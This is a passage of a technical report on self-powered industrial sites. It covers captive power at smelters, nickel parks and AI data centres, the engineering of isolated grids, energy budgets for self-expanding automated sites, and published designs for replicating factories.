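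The International Aluminium Institute's *Facts* page puts the share of electricity that smelters generate themselves at about 30%, which looks too low for the world today given the institute's own data for China. China makes about 60% of the world's aluminium, and its smelters generated 331 TWh of their electricity in 2024 and bought 253 TWh, according to institute data in AlCircle's *Aluminium nears 46Mt, exceeds 45Mt cap*. China's captive plants therefore supply 57% of its smelters' electricity, or about a third of the electricity used for aluminium smelting worldwide. S&P Global also reports 57%, from the Chinese research firm Antaike. The two figures may share a source, because the institute relies on outside sources or estimates for China, according to the notes to its *Primary Aluminium Smelting Power Consumption*.

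An earlier report, the International Aluminium Institute's *Aluminium Sector Greenhouse Gas Pathways to 2050* (2021), fits the other evidence better. It states that public grids supplied only a third of the industry's power. In Asia outside China, smelters generated 97% of the electricity they used, in some cases because the local grid was unreliable when the owner built the smelter.

Captive power is common in other industries too. Indian companies had more than 80 GW of captive capacity in March 2024, compared with 442 GW at utilities, according to Power Line's *All India Electricity Statistics, General Review 2025* (2026). China had 142 GW of captive coal plants at the end of 2017, and in Xinjiang they made up 49% of coal capacity, according to IHS Markit's *The End of Cheap Electricity* (2018). Many captive plants in both countries also have a grid connection, so these totals are weak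 evidence of how common island operation is.

Indonesia had 19.3 GW of industrial coal plants with no connection to the national grid as of July 2025, according to *Out of sight, out of control* (Hasan and Hummer, 2026). An official estimate put the country's captive capacity across all fuels at 25.9 GW in 2024, over 75% of it coal (Invezz, *Indonesia's green power shift needs $92B, faces funding hurdles, coal addiction*, 2025).

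### Weiqiao's private grid

Weiqiao, a textile and aluminium group in the Chinese province of Shandong, has one of the largest private power systems in the world. Its founder, Zhang Shiping, used cheap electricity from his own coal plants to expand his textile business and then moved into aluminium. Other companies in Shandong followed him in building coal plants, but Zhang also built his own grid, as *Can China Clean Up After the Aluminium King?* describes.

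By July 2017 Weiqiao's aluminium company had 8.73 GW of captive capacity, and its smelters could make 4.91 million tonnes of aluminium a year, according to SMM's *Weiqiao Aluminum & Electricity Expands Capacity Rapidly* (2017). Slater reports in *Coal power and privilege* (Dialogue Earth) that the captive plants ran at roughly 80% of capacity in 2016, while thermal plants across Shandong averaged 59%. The public grid operator did not control the captive plants' output, and a smelter uses almost the same power at every hour.

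At 80% of capacity, Weiqiao's power plants would have averaged 7.0 GW, enough to smelt 4.4 million tonnes of aluminium a year. That is about nine-tenths of what its smelters could make, and the group's other factories also needed power. Weiqiao must therefore have bought some electricity, run its plants above 80% or left some smelting cells idle.

The group still relied heavily on outside supplies and a large workforce. Its power plants would have burned about 25 million tonnes of coal a year, much of it from other provinces. Ships brought bauxite from as far away as Guinea. The aluminium company employed about 160,000 people in Binzhou.

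The government made Weiqiao close some generating units in September 2016, even though the company had its own grid. Weiqiao has since turned to hydropower in the southern province of Yunnan for about two million tonnes of its yearly aluminium output. Wood Mackenzie notes that the old strategy of building the power plant first and the smelter later has become harder to sustain. But hydropower from a public grid is also risky. When drought reduced Yunnan's supply in 2022 and 2023, the province ordered smelters to cut production.

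### Indonesia's nickel parks

The nickel parks are industrial estates where several companies smelt ore with electricity from shared power plants. Hasan and Hummer report 4,540 MW of coal capacity at the Weda Bay park in North Maluku and 3,360 MW at the Morowali park on Sulawesi. The newest units at both sites are rated at 380 MW. Tenants include ventures of the Chinese companies Tsingshan and Huayou Cobalt and the French company Eramet.

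An industrial park with no outside connection has to divide a fixed supply of electricity. Tsingshan reportedly asked some nickel producers at Weda Bay to cut output so it could use their electricity for aluminium, according to a news item published with SMM's *What happens when China’s aluminium production peaks?*. CREA's *Indonesia's aluminium downstream* (2026) reports that many of Indonesia's planned aluminium plants would also run on captive coal, so more competition for power is likely.

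The parks import nearly everything except the ore. Coal arrives by sea, largely from Borneo, and Chinese companies supply most of the boilers and turbines and much of the finance. Indonesia restricts new coal plants but exempts those that serve strategic metal processing, so the parks also depend on government permission.

### Systems with their own fuel

Norilsk, in the Russian Arctic, comes closer to energy closure because the mining company Nornickel controls the fuel as well as the generators. It runs three gas-fired heat and power plants and two hydroelectric stations, with a total capacity of about 2.2 GW, on a grid with no link to the rest of Russia. The gas comes by pipeline from the company's own fields, and the hydroelectric stations supply around half of the electricity. The system powers mines and smelters and heats a city of about 180,000 people.

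Nornickel stores diesel in case the gas supply fails. In May 2020 one of its tanks collapsed and spilled about 21,000 tonnes, enough to run a 400 MW plant for roughly ten days. Even this system depends on outside factories for its machines. Most heavy equipment arrives by ship, and the company bought new turbines for its older hydroelectric station from manufacturers elsewhere in Russia.

East Hope's complex at Zhundong, in Xinjiang, burns coal from nearby mines to make aluminium and pure silicon. Solar panels need both, so the complex carries out two of the most energy-intensive steps in making them. But it does not make its own boilers and turbines, and turning silicon into panels takes several more factories.

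Aluminium Bahrain (Alba) generates nearly all its electricity in its own gas-fired plants and gets the gas from the state energy company. It made about 1.6 million tonnes of aluminium in 2024, which takes an average of 2.6 GW. It also has a link to the national grid. In April 2017 a power failure stopped one of its production lines, which took months to return to full output.

### Data centres with their own turbines

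AI companies have turned to captive power mainly because a grid connection can take years. In 2024 xAI began running its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, on trailer-mounted gas turbines. By spring 2025 an environmental group had counted 35 turbines there, with a total capacity of about 420 MW. The public grid later supplied 150 MW, and xAI removed some of the turbines. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe planned a gas plant of about 360 MW beside a grid-connected data centre for OpenAI.

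Many developers use small turbines or engines to avoid the wait for large gas turbines. Once built, these can start running very quickly. xAI says it built the first phase of its Memphis site in 122 days. It achieved this speed by using machines that other companies had already made. The fuel came through a public pipeline.

Training an AI model puts a difficult load on a small grid. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so demand can jump by tens of megawatts in less than a second. xAI installed large batteries that can absorb these swings.

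### What island operation requires

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. In a coal, gas, nuclear or hydroelectric plant, a heavy rotor turns in step with the alternating current. If demand exceeds supply, the rotors give up some of their kinetic energy and slow down, and the grid's frequency falls. Engineers call this stored energy inertia and express it as a constant H, the number of seconds for which the rotors could supply their full rated power from it alone. For large steam turbines, H is about 4 seconds.

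When a generator fails, the frequency begins to fall at a rate of

normal frequency × lost power ÷ (2 × H × rated power of the remaining generators)

Consider an isolated 50 Hz grid with ten 380 MW coal units, similar in scale to Weda Bay. Each unit runs at 90% of its rating, so together they supply 3,420 MW. If one unit trips, the grid loses 342 MW, and the other nine have a combined rating of 3,420 MW. The frequency falls at

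50 × 342 ÷ (2 × 4 × 3,420) = 0.63 Hz per second

At 0.63 Hz per second, the frequency would fall to 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. Many grids start to disconnect customers automatically at around that level, because running too slowly can damage turbines. The nine remaining units have just enough spare capacity to replace the lost power, but their valves and boilers take time to respond. If their extra output builds up evenly over five seconds, the frequency drops by half of 0.63 × 5, or about 1.6 Hz, to 48.4 Hz. On a grid a hundred times larger, the same loss would lower the frequency by less than 0.02 Hz in that time.

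A battery that delivered the missing 342 MW after a fifth of a second would limit the fall in frequency to about 0.13 Hz. Disconnecting aluminium smelter cells that use 342 MW also restores the balance almost at once, and the cells tolerate a short interruption. But the sudden loss of a large smelter is dangerous, because it leaves the generators with too much steam and they speed up.

A small base needs much more spare generating capacity, relative to its load, than a large one to cover the loss of one generator. If a base has ten equal units, each can run at up to 90% of its rating. If it has only two, each can run at no more than 50%, so the base needs twice as much generating capacity as its load. Island operation therefore becomes easier as a base grows, as long as it adds more units and doesn't just build bigger ones.

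Cuba had no such margin in October 2024. Its national grid is not connected to any other country's, and it was already short of fuel and spare parts. When its largest power plant failed on 18 October, the whole grid collapsed. It collapsed again several times over the next few days as operators tried to restore it.

#### Inverters and short circuits

Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, which provide no inertia unless they are designed to imitate it electronically. Most inverters are grid-following. They measure the grid's voltage and supply current in step with it, and they shut down without that voltage. A grid-forming inverter produces the voltage itself and, when supplied by a charged battery, can correct changes in frequency faster than a steam turbine can.

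In October 2024 a storm brought down transmission towers on the line connecting the Australian mining town of Broken Hill to the main grid. The area had about 250 MW of wind and solar power and a 50 MW battery, far more than the town needed, but their operators had not set them up to work without the main grid. The town therefore relied on a backup gas turbine, which failed repeatedly while a second one was out of service for maintenance. Blackouts recurred until engineers put up temporary towers about two weeks later.

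An isolated grid also has to detect short circuits. A spinning generator drives several times its normal current into a short circuit, and this fault current trips the circuit breakers. An inverter limits its current to little more than the normal level to protect its electronics, so ordinary breakers may not trip. One remedy is a synchronous condenser, a large machine that spins without a turbine and supplies inertia and fault current. It requires steel and copper to build and draws power continuously while running.

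#### Starting from nothing

Restarting a grid after a total blackout is called a black start. A coal plant typically uses 5 to 10% of its output for its own pumps, fans and coal mills, so a 380 MW unit needs 19 to 38 MW before it can generate anything. The first power has to come from a hydroelectric station, a diesel engine or a grid-forming battery. Operators then connect lines, generators and customers in small steps, because too large a step can cause another blackout.

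After the blackout of 28 April 2025, Spain restarted its grid with its own hydroelectric stations and help from France and Morocco. An isolated base would have to restart its grid using only its own equipment, and it would have only a few hours before its smelters started to freeze.

### Isolated grids with mostly renewable power

Small isolated grids have reached high shares of renewable electricity, but nearly all keep enough fuel-burning capacity to cover long shortages. The table compares four such grids.

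| System | Renewable supply and storage | Renewable share | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodiak, Alaska | Over 30 MW hydro, 9 MW wind, 3 MW battery | Over 99% | Diesel |
| El Hierro, Spain | 11.5 MW wind, 11.3 MW pumped hydro | 56% in 2018 | Diesel |
| Agnew gold mine, Australia | 18 MW wind, 4 MW solar, 13 MW battery | 50–60% | 21 MW gas and diesel |
| Chifeng ammonia plant, China | Wind, solar and batteries | 100% by design | Lower production |

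Kodiak does best because most of its power comes from a reservoir, which supplies electricity whenever the island needs it. Wind power lets the island save water for later. The main difficulty has been sudden changes in demand. When the port installed a large electric crane, the local utility smoothed out the jumps by adding two flywheels, heavy spinning wheels that store energy for a few seconds.

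El Hierro, a Canary Island with no large river, stores wind power by pumping water to a reservoir about 650 metres above a lower one that holds 150,000 cubic metres. A full cycle yields roughly 240 MWh, or about two days of the island's average use. In the summer of 2019 El Hierro ran for 24 days on renewable power alone, but two days of storage isn't enough for the calmer months. The station sometimes runs its pumps and turbines at the same time to keep the frequency steady, which wastes part of the stored energy.

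The battery at the Agnew mine holds only 4 MWh, about 20 minutes at full output. It keeps the mine running while the engines start. A battery this small takes little energy to make, but this approach works only if there is fuel for the engines.

Backup plants can also fail. On 30 July 2023 a fire at the only large power plant on La Gomera, next to El Hierro, blacked out the island. The power company shipped in generators from other islands to help restore full service, which took more than two days. Alice Springs, in central Australia, lost power in October 2019 after cloud cut its solar output and the remaining generators could not meet demand. Some customers had no power for about nine hours.

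#### Industry on wind and sun alone

The ammonia plant at Chifeng, in Inner Mongolia, is much closer to what a large automated base would need. Envision, a Chinese wind turbine maker, opened it in July 2025 with a design capacity of 320,000 tonnes a year and no connection to the public grid. Each tonne of ammonia contains about 178 kg of hydrogen, which takes about 9 MWh of electricity to make. The rest is nitrogen, and separating it from air and compressing both gases takes about 1 MWh more. At full capacity the plant would therefore use an average of about 365 MW, roughly 20 times as much as Kodiak.

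Envision varies the plant's production with the weather and uses batteries with grid-forming inverters to handle rapid changes in power. Several years of output data would show whether the plant can reach its design capacity and how quickly the varying power supply wears out its electrolysers.

Caixin Global's *Standalone power networks disrupt traditional grid models* (2025), published four months before the Chifeng plant opened, cast doubt on isolated wind and solar grids. It argued that coal had kept older isolated grids such as Weiqiao's steady, and that present storage could hardly smooth the large swings in wind and solar output. It favoured keeping a large public grid as a "reservoir". Chifeng weakens this argument in the case of a chemical plant that can slow down, but not in the case of an aluminium smelter, which has to keep its cells hot.

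Most Chinese companies have chosen something between the two. Under the green power direct connection policy, a wind or solar farm supplies a factory through a dedicated line and a private distribution network (Caixin Global, *China takes on green energy gridlock with direct connections*, 2026). By April 2026 the authorities had approved 99 of these projects, with 34 GW of wind and solar capacity (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection*, 2026). Many keep a connection to the public grid for emergencies. Caixin Global's *What does the isolated power supply mode mean* (2025) describes a dispute over how much these users should pay for standby supply, which the grid has to keep ready even if a factory rarely uses it. An isolated base avoids the fee but has to build its own spare capacity.

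### Running power plants and building them

These systems leave little doubt that heavy industry can run on its own power for decades, at least with coal, gas or hydropower and a skilled workforce. But they all bought their generators from factories elsewhere, so they provide almost no evidence that such a system could build its own new power plants.

Weiqiao's aluminium capacity rose from 1.84 million tonnes in 2013 to 4.91 million in March 2017, a growth rate of about 0.3 per year. Going by the years in which plants started up, Indonesia's captive coal capacity grew from about 11.5 GW at the end of 2022 to 19.3 GW in mid-2025, a rate of 0.21 per year, or a doubling time of 3.3 years. Recorded capacity nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025, but some of that increase came from late record-keeping.

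Energy did not limit this growth. A coal plant and its mine have an energy payback time of roughly ten weeks, as given earlier. With an average lag of one year, growing at 0.21 to 0.3 per year therefore takes only 5 to 8% of the plants' output. The owners did not have to set aside even that much, because the makers of boilers and turbines got electricity and fuel from their own suppliers. The owners' growth depended on orders, loans, permits and the demand for metal.

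The main obstacle to self-sufficiency would have been manufacturing equipment rather than bulk materials. The park at Morowali includes a steelworks that can make at least 3.5 million tonnes a year, and the steel in a one-gigawatt coal plant equals about five days of that output. But the park lacks the equipment to turn steel into high-pressure boilers, turbine rotors, generators and transformers, as well as the factories that make this equipment.

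Getting spare parts would become a problem sooner than building new plants. The hottest parts of a large gas turbine typically need repair or replacement after three or four years of continuous running. When Western manufacturers stopped servicing their turbines in Russia in 2022, the government allowed power companies to idle some of them to reduce wear. An isolated base with imported gas turbines would probably be in a worse position, because Russia has a large engineering industry. Coal plants and hydroelectric stations are easier to maintain, because a competent workshop can make many of their parts.

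Loans also give a company access to outside energy, because they let it buy equipment made with that energy before its own plants have produced anything. Rhodium Group's *Minerals, Metals, and Megawatts* attributes much of the rapid growth of China's energy-intensive industry to local government incentives and cheap credit for state-owned companies. An isolated base can't borrow energy this way, so the growth rates of these companies may be a poor guide to its own.

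Evidence that power plants can run without human labour is lacking mostly for repairs. Many wind farms, solar farms and hydroelectric stations already run remotely for long periods with no staff on site. People still have to repair failed gearboxes and leaking boiler tubes, and large coal plants need crews every day. None of the cases here has run for years without human repairs.

China comes much closer to both running and building its own power supply. It makes nearly all the turbines, boilers, panels and batteries it installs, and by the third quarter of 2025 it had about 1,700 GW of wind and solar capacity, according to Caixin Global. But China's factories, like the American ones in Freitas and Merkle's argument, rely on human workers and imports. There is no working example, at a scale between China and an industrial park that buys its turbines, to show how small a base could be and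 still build its own power plants.

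## A worked energy budget for a self-expanding site

A desert solar site that delivers 1 GW on average and uses 70% of that for growth would double its capacity in about 2.7 years. By the same calculation, a site with coal plants and its own mine would double in about 1.1 years, and one with nuclear reactors in about 1.9 years. The weakest assumption behind all three figures is that the site can make every part it needs.

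### Materials in the solar plant

At the desert yield used earlier, 1,900 kWh a year per kilowatt of panels, the site needs 4.6 GW of panels to average 1 GW. In the IEA PVPS inventory, a current panel with glass on both sides weighs 12.5 kg per square metre with its frame and is rated at 232 watts per square metre. A megawatt of these panels covers 4,310 square metres and contains 42 tonnes of glass.

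The rest of the plant is harder to estimate. IEA PVPS advises more caution with its data on mounts and wiring than with its panel data. The figures for steel in the mounts, copper in the cables and concrete in the foundations are assumptions. The range for concrete is especially wide because some mounts stand on driven steel piles and need almost none. The calculation assumes aluminium frames, although they could be steel.

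The table multiplies the central tonnages by the all-electric energy figures given earlier. Concrete is one-seventh cement. Plastics, which seal the panels and insulate the cables, are assumed to need 100 GJ per tonne.

| Material | Low (t/MW) | Central (t/MW) | High (t/MW) | Whole site (thousand t) | GJ per tonne | Energy (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 25 | 35 | 60 | 161 | 13 | 0.58 |
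| Aluminium | 4 | 5 | 8 | 23 | 80 | 0.51 |
| Copper | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 16 | 30 | 0.13 |
| Concrete | 5 | 30 | 60 | 138 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Glass | 37 | 42 | 50 | 193 | 10 | 0.54 |
| Silicon | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 | 9 | 285 | 0.73 |
| Plastics | 6 | 7 | 10 | 32 | 100 | 0.89 |

The plant weighs about 570,000 tonnes, and its materials take 3.4 TWh to make. Silicon accounts for less than 2% of the mass but a fifth of the energy. Plastics account for an even larger share of the energy, and making them from carbon dioxide on site would probably take more than 100 GJ per tonne. For comparison, coal plants with an average output of 1 GW contain about 59,000 tonnes of steel and 188,000 tonnes of concrete, not counting the mine.

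### Comparison with published figures

Sawing wafers, making cells and assembling panels add 0.5 TWh, bringing the total to 3.9 TWh, or 0.85 MWh per kilowatt of panels. The figure per kilowatt falls to 0.7 MWh if all the tonnages are low and rises to 1.2 MWh if all are high.

Beck's figure for a utility-scale solar farm, 2.0 to 2.2 MWh of primary energy per kilowatt, converts to 1.3 to 1.4 MWh of electricity at the rate used earlier for solar panels (about 0.63 units of delivered electricity per unit of primary energy). It includes inverters, transport, installation and a grid connection, which together come to 0.3 to 0.4 MWh after conversion. Adding these to the 0.85 MWh gives about 1.2 MWh. Shaping the metal and making the chemicals could well account for the rest of Beck's figure.

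Studies with a wider boundary find 13,600 to 14,800 MJ of primary energy per kilowatt, according to Beck, or 2.4 to 2.6 MWh of delivered electricity. This agrees with the 2.5 MWh implied by Binder's payback time. The budget uses a central value of 2.5 MWh and a low value of 1.3 MWh. The high value, 4.0 MWh, treats all the primary energy in the wider studies as electricity. Counting materials alone would give about a third of the central value.

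### Storage, power lines and factories

Scaled up from the one-megawatt desert example, a continuous supply needs 4.9 GW of panels and 17 GWh of lithium-ion batteries. Making the batteries takes 5.1 TWh, and they would weigh roughly 120,000 tonnes at an assumed 7 kg per kilowatt-hour.

Grid reinforcement typically adds 10 to 15% to the embodied energy of solar power, according to Beck. A site with its factories next to the panels might need less, so the budget allows 5 to 15%, with 10% as the central value. The payback time is then 1.4 years for solar power used only by day and 2.1 years with batteries.

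The budget sets b at half a year, where b is the time the factories and mines take to handle as much energy as went into building them. This is longer than the estimates for single processes because it also covers buildings, roads and mines, for which there is less evidence. Running only in the daytime multiplies b by 4.6, as before.

### Robots, computing and other running loads

*The AI Industrial Explosion* allows about 1 kW for a humanoid robot and 12 kW for a server with eight AI chips. Binder assumes that a robot works nearly all 8,760 hours of the year and so replaces about four people who each work 2,000 hours. One server provides the computing needed to replace about 130 workers. Replacing a worker who does physical labour therefore takes about 0.25 kW for the robot's body and 0.09 kW for computing.

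It is uncertain how many workers the site would need without automation. Weiqiao's aluminium company employed about 23,000 people per gigawatt of power used, but assembling panels or machine tools takes many more workers per unit of electricity than smelting does. If the site had 100,000 jobs to fill, all of them physical, it would need 25,000 robots and 770 servers, which would draw 34 MW, or only 3.4% of its output.

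The figure for computing could be far too low. Binder relies on researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and its plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If each job took ten times as much computing as Binder assumes, the load would rise to 117 MW and the solar site with batteries would double in 3.0 years instead of 2.7. If each job took a hundred times as much, robots and computers would use about 950 MW, and the site could hardly grow.

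The site also has to pump water, cool buildings, repair equipment and make goods other than power plants, including the robots themselves. Making a 70 kg robot at 200 MJ per kilogram takes 14 GJ, so making all 25,000 takes about 0.1 TWh. The central budget sets aside 66 MW for upkeep and 200 MW for other production. After these and the 34 MW for robots and computing, 700 MW remains for growth, a reinvested share of 0.7.

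### Doubling times for four supplies

As in the exact formula for reactors, the calculation spreads the energy evenly over a construction time of D years. Combined with the term for factories, this gives

f = (T ÷ D) × (1 + bλ) × (exp(λD) − 1)

The table lists the inputs. The payback time for coal is twice the ten weeks calculated earlier, because that calculation had a narrower boundary than Binder's solar figure. The nuclear figure already has a wide boundary. Coal and nuclear get the same allowance for power lines as solar.

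| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel output (MWh per kW per year) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Energy for panels, installed (MWh per kW) | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Power lines (added to generator energy) | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Batteries (units of energy per unit of capacity) | 190 | 300 | 700 |
| Factories and mines, b | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year |
| Solar construction time (years) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
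| Coal plant and mine, payback time (years) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Coal construction time (years) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Nuclear payback time (years) | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Nuclear construction time (years) | 3 | 5.2 | 9.6 |
| Robots and computing (MW) | 9 | 34 | 137 |
| Upkeep (MW) | 40 | 66 | 100 |
| Other production (MW) | 50 | 200 | 460 |

The reinvested share is 0.9 if the last three rows all take their low values and 0.3 if they all take their high values. The next table gives doubling times in years. Each row after the first changes one input from its most favourable value to its least favourable and keeps the others at their central values.

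| Input changed | Solar by day | Solar with batteries | Coal | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Generator payback time | 1.7–3.6 | 1.9–3.6 | 0.8–1.7 | 1.2–2.4 |
| Reinvested share | 2.2–4.8 | 2.2–5.5 | 1.0–1.8 | 1.7–2.9 |
| Construction time (lag) | 2.5–2.9 | 2.6–3.0 | 0.9–1.5 | 1.5–2.7 |
| Storage | – | 2.5–3.5 | – | – |
| Factory energy | 2.0–3.2 | 2.5–2.9 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.8–2.0 |

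For solar power, the reinvested share affects the doubling time most, partly because its range is so wide. In the equation, halving this share has the same effect as doubling the whole payback time. But nobody knows how much of its output an automated site would need for other purposes, whereas the energy needed to make panels has been studied for decades. Panel output and power lines matter less. Within their ranges, neither changes the doubling time of the site with batteries by more than about 0.2 years.

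Daytime-only production and production with batteries give almost equal results. A site that runs only by day uses no energy to build batteries, but it puts 38% of its reinvested energy into factories and mines, compared with 11% for the site with batteries. Factories that take less energy to build would therefore favour daytime-only production, at least for processes that can stop at night.

Coal grows fastest because its plants take so little energy to build, and its lead would be larger if they took less time. Gas plants contain less metal than coal plants, so they might do as well if the site could make the turbines and drill its own wells, though the budget has no separate figure for the wells. Nuclear growth depends about equally on payback time, reinvested share and construction time. A nuclear site growing at the central rate would have 5.6 GW of reactors under construction for each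 gigawatt in operation, so a site with a single large reactor would have to build five or six at once.

Errors in several inputs can add up. The solar site with batteries doubles in 1.1 years if every input takes its most favourable value except panel output, which stays at 1.9. If every input takes its least favourable value, doubling takes more than ten years.

### What the budget leaves out

The equation treats factories as if they could be any size. In its first year, the solar site with batteries would add about 1.4 GW of panels and 5 GWh of batteries. The complete panel factory that Fraunhofer ISE modelled for IEA PVPS makes 5 GW a year. A small site would have to leave most of such a factory's capacity idle or build a smaller and probably less efficient one, so the first doublings should take longer than the table shows.

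Location also matters more than the energy total implies. Few deserts have iron ore, bauxite, copper ore and pure quartz close together. Moving materials by electric train takes little energy, but the site would have to build the railway. It would also need water for its cell factory. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) gives a figure of about 120 litres per square metre of cells, which comes to roughly 700,000 cubic metres for the first year's panels. Desalinating that much takes only about 3 GWh, but an inland site may have no seawater.

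The budget's largest omission is the parts the site cannot make. Each 100 kW inverter in the IEA PVPS inventory contains about 41 grams of microchips and 0.7 square metres of circuit board. Large plants usually have 0.75 kW of inverters per kilowatt of panels. At that ratio, the site with batteries has about 37,000 of these inverters, which contain 1.5 tonnes of chips in total. A stockpile of 10 tonnes would supply enough chips for the inverters in almost three more doublings, or about eight years of growth, but battery controls, motors and robots would also need chips.

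AI chips are harder to stockpile because the site must keep replacing them even when it isn't growing. If servers last five years, the site needs about 150 new ones a year to keep its 770 running. Without imports or a chip factory of its own, it would gradually lose the computing that runs its robots, however much power it had.

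## Designs for self-powered replicating factories

Three published designs for replicating factories, two for the Moon and one for a desert on Earth, specify their power source. The growth of the desert machines would be limited mainly by their energy supply. In the later lunar design, power is plentiful and slow 3D printers limit growth. The earlier lunar design, from NASA's 1980 summer study, assumes its copying time instead of deriving it, but gives enough detail to check whether the energy would suffice.

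### Power and materials on the Moon

The Moon has no weather, so a panel that follows the sun gives full output for two weeks, then nothing for about 354 hours. By the rule given earlier, enough lithium-ion batteries for a night that long would add about 12 years to the energy payback time. A lunar factory therefore has to stop at night, burn a stored fuel, or stand near the south pole, where, according to NASA (2025), limited areas get almost continuous sunlight.

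A lunar factory that shuts down at night needs only two machines to do the work of one running continuously, compared with 4.6 in the desert example. But its furnaces could freeze during the two-week night, when the ground falls below −150 °C.

The Moon's vacuum makes it easy to deposit thin films of metal or silicon, but the factory must radiate its waste heat because there is no air or water to carry it away. The soil of the dark lunar plains holds plenty of iron (13%), aluminium (7%) and silicon (20%), according to data in Freitas and Gilbreath's study. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so producing a tonne of copper takes about 70,000 tonnes of soil, compared with about 175 tonnes of ore on Earth. The study's factory instead makes its wire from aluminium and insulates it with spun basalt.

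### NASA's 100-tonne seed

The study team chose a seed of 100 tonnes partly because about four Apollo missions could have landed that much. Some of the equipment was also close to its minimum size, and earlier estimates for similar factories ranged from 15 to 433 tonnes. The team then assumed the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own parts in one working year, and estimated the machines and power this would take.

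The factory would need an estimated 0.47 to 11.5 MW of power, with a nominal value of 1.7 MW. Most of this goes to the chemical plant, which uses hydrofluoric acid to extract elements from the soil and needs 0.38 to 11 MW. The power comes from a roof of solar cells, 120 metres across and weighing 22 tonnes, that covers the whole factory. To supply 1.7 MW, each square metre has to produce 150 watts, which is reasonable in lunar sunlight.

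Running at 1.7 MW for a working year uses about 540 MJ per kilogram of new factory, over five times the 100 MJ allowed earlier for ordinary machinery. If making the solar roof takes this average energy per kilogram, its payback time is 0.22 working years, and energy would not prevent the factory from being copied in a year. At 11.5 MW the payback time is 1.5 working years, so the roof could not produce even the energy needed to replace itself in the time allowed for copying the whole factory. Whether energy limits this factory depends on the power use of its chemical plant, which the team could estimate only to within a factor of 30.

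The study's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the factory runs only in daylight. It gives 512 factories after ten working years if each one builds its own copy, and 12,367 if they all work together on one copy at a time, because each new factory then starts building sooner. The second case is the continuous growth described earlier, at a rate of 1 per working year, which gives a doubling time of about 1.4 calendar years.

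A second design in the same study might need gigawatts of power. Its designers rejected a nuclear plant as too heavy and too hard to copy, and chose a solar station covering tens of square kilometres. Each factory would also make the panels for its copies, so the design explicitly includes energy closure. At night, generators could burn aluminium, magnesium or calcium made with spare daytime power.

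Metal fuel would be an inefficient and heavy way to store energy for the night. With a generator that is 30% efficient, supplying 1 MW until sunrise takes about 140 tonnes of aluminium. Making that aluminium with inert anodes would use more than seven times the electricity the generator produces from it. The factory could recycle the oxide, but the first stock of fuel for a 1.7 MW seed would weigh more than twice as much as the seed.

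### Auxons

Klaus Lackner of Los Alamos National Laboratory and Christopher Wendt of the University of Wisconsin published their desert design in 1995 in *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems*. They called the machines auxons, from the Greek for "to grow". Freitas and Merkle describe robots 10 to 30 cm long that run on electrified ceramic tracks, with about one robot for every ten square metres. Some scrape up the top inch of soil and carry it to ovens, and others shape what the ovens produce into panels and machine parts.

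The ovens separate the ten most common elements in the soil at temperatures of up to 2,300 °C. The process is carbothermic, meaning that carbon and heat do much of the work. Bass, in *Robot, Build Thyself*, a magazine profile of the two physicists, outlines the cycle. For iron, it amounts to four reactions:

2 FeO + Si → 2 Fe + SiO₂

SiO₂ + 2 C → Si + 2 CO

2 CO + 2 H₂ → 2 C + 2 H₂O

2 H₂O → 2 H₂ + O₂

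Silicon removes the oxygen from iron oxide, carbon removes it from the resulting silicon oxide, and hydrogen removes it from the resulting carbon oxides, forming water. An electric current splits the water to recover the hydrogen. The silicon, carbon and hydrogen are all reused, so the colony uses up only soil and energy. Aluminium binds oxygen too strongly for silicon to remove it, so carbon removes it directly, at the highest temperatures in the process.

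This cycle recovers the carbon that today's silicon furnaces consume. Recovery takes about 7 kWh of electrolysis per kilogram of silicon, in addition to the arc furnace's 12 kWh. The cycle also avoids the fluorine compounds that aluminium smelters need. Lackner and Wendt insisted on common elements because extracting rare ones would mean processing far more soil, which takes energy and slows growth.

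Freitas and Merkle give a doubling time of three to six months, which tightly limits the energy available for growth. Bass reports daytime sunlight of 300 to 1,000 watts per square metre, and says a million square kilometres would produce 25 times the world's electricity. World electricity production averaged about 1.5 terawatts in the mid-1990s, so the colony would average about 37 watts per square metre, or 330 kWh per square metre a year. To double in three to six months, it could use at most 120 to 240 kWh to build each new square metre, including the panel, the track and a share of the robots and ovens.

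Going by Binder's payback time, building a solar farm with today's technology takes about 580 kWh per square metre of panel, not counting robots or ovens. A colony that needed 580 kWh per square metre would take at least 15 months to double at the same output. Removing oxygen from the soil would also take energy. An inch of soil weighs about 38 kg per square metre, nearly half of it oxygen, and removing all the oxygen would take about 110 kWh per square metre for splitting water alone. Most of the soil would have to stay as oxide, in glass and ceramic. Auxons could still reach the published doubling time if their panels were much lighter than today's, but the chemistry does not establish that they would be.

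Bass's account of the growth is also inconsistent. He describes a colony the size of a football field that doubles every six months and covers the continent in ten years. At that rate it would double twenty times and cover only about 5,600 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Delaware. To cover North America in ten years, it would have to double every 3.7 months.

In principle, the colony needs nothing from outside after an initial supply of machines, silicon and carbon. Freitas and Merkle point out that the 1995 paper never lists the elements in the auxons or in their furnaces, sensors and chip plant. Lackner and Wendt admitted that hydrogen is a problem because it leaks easily at 1,800 °C and can explode in air.

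The Sahara Solar Breeder Project is based on a similar idea but would make a narrower range of products. *The 2 Ingredients for Self-Replicating Solar Power* (Welsh, 2010) describes its plan to refine desert sand into silicon for solar panels, which would power more refineries and panel factories. The project's leaders hoped to meet half of the world's energy needs by 2050.

### Starting small on the Moon

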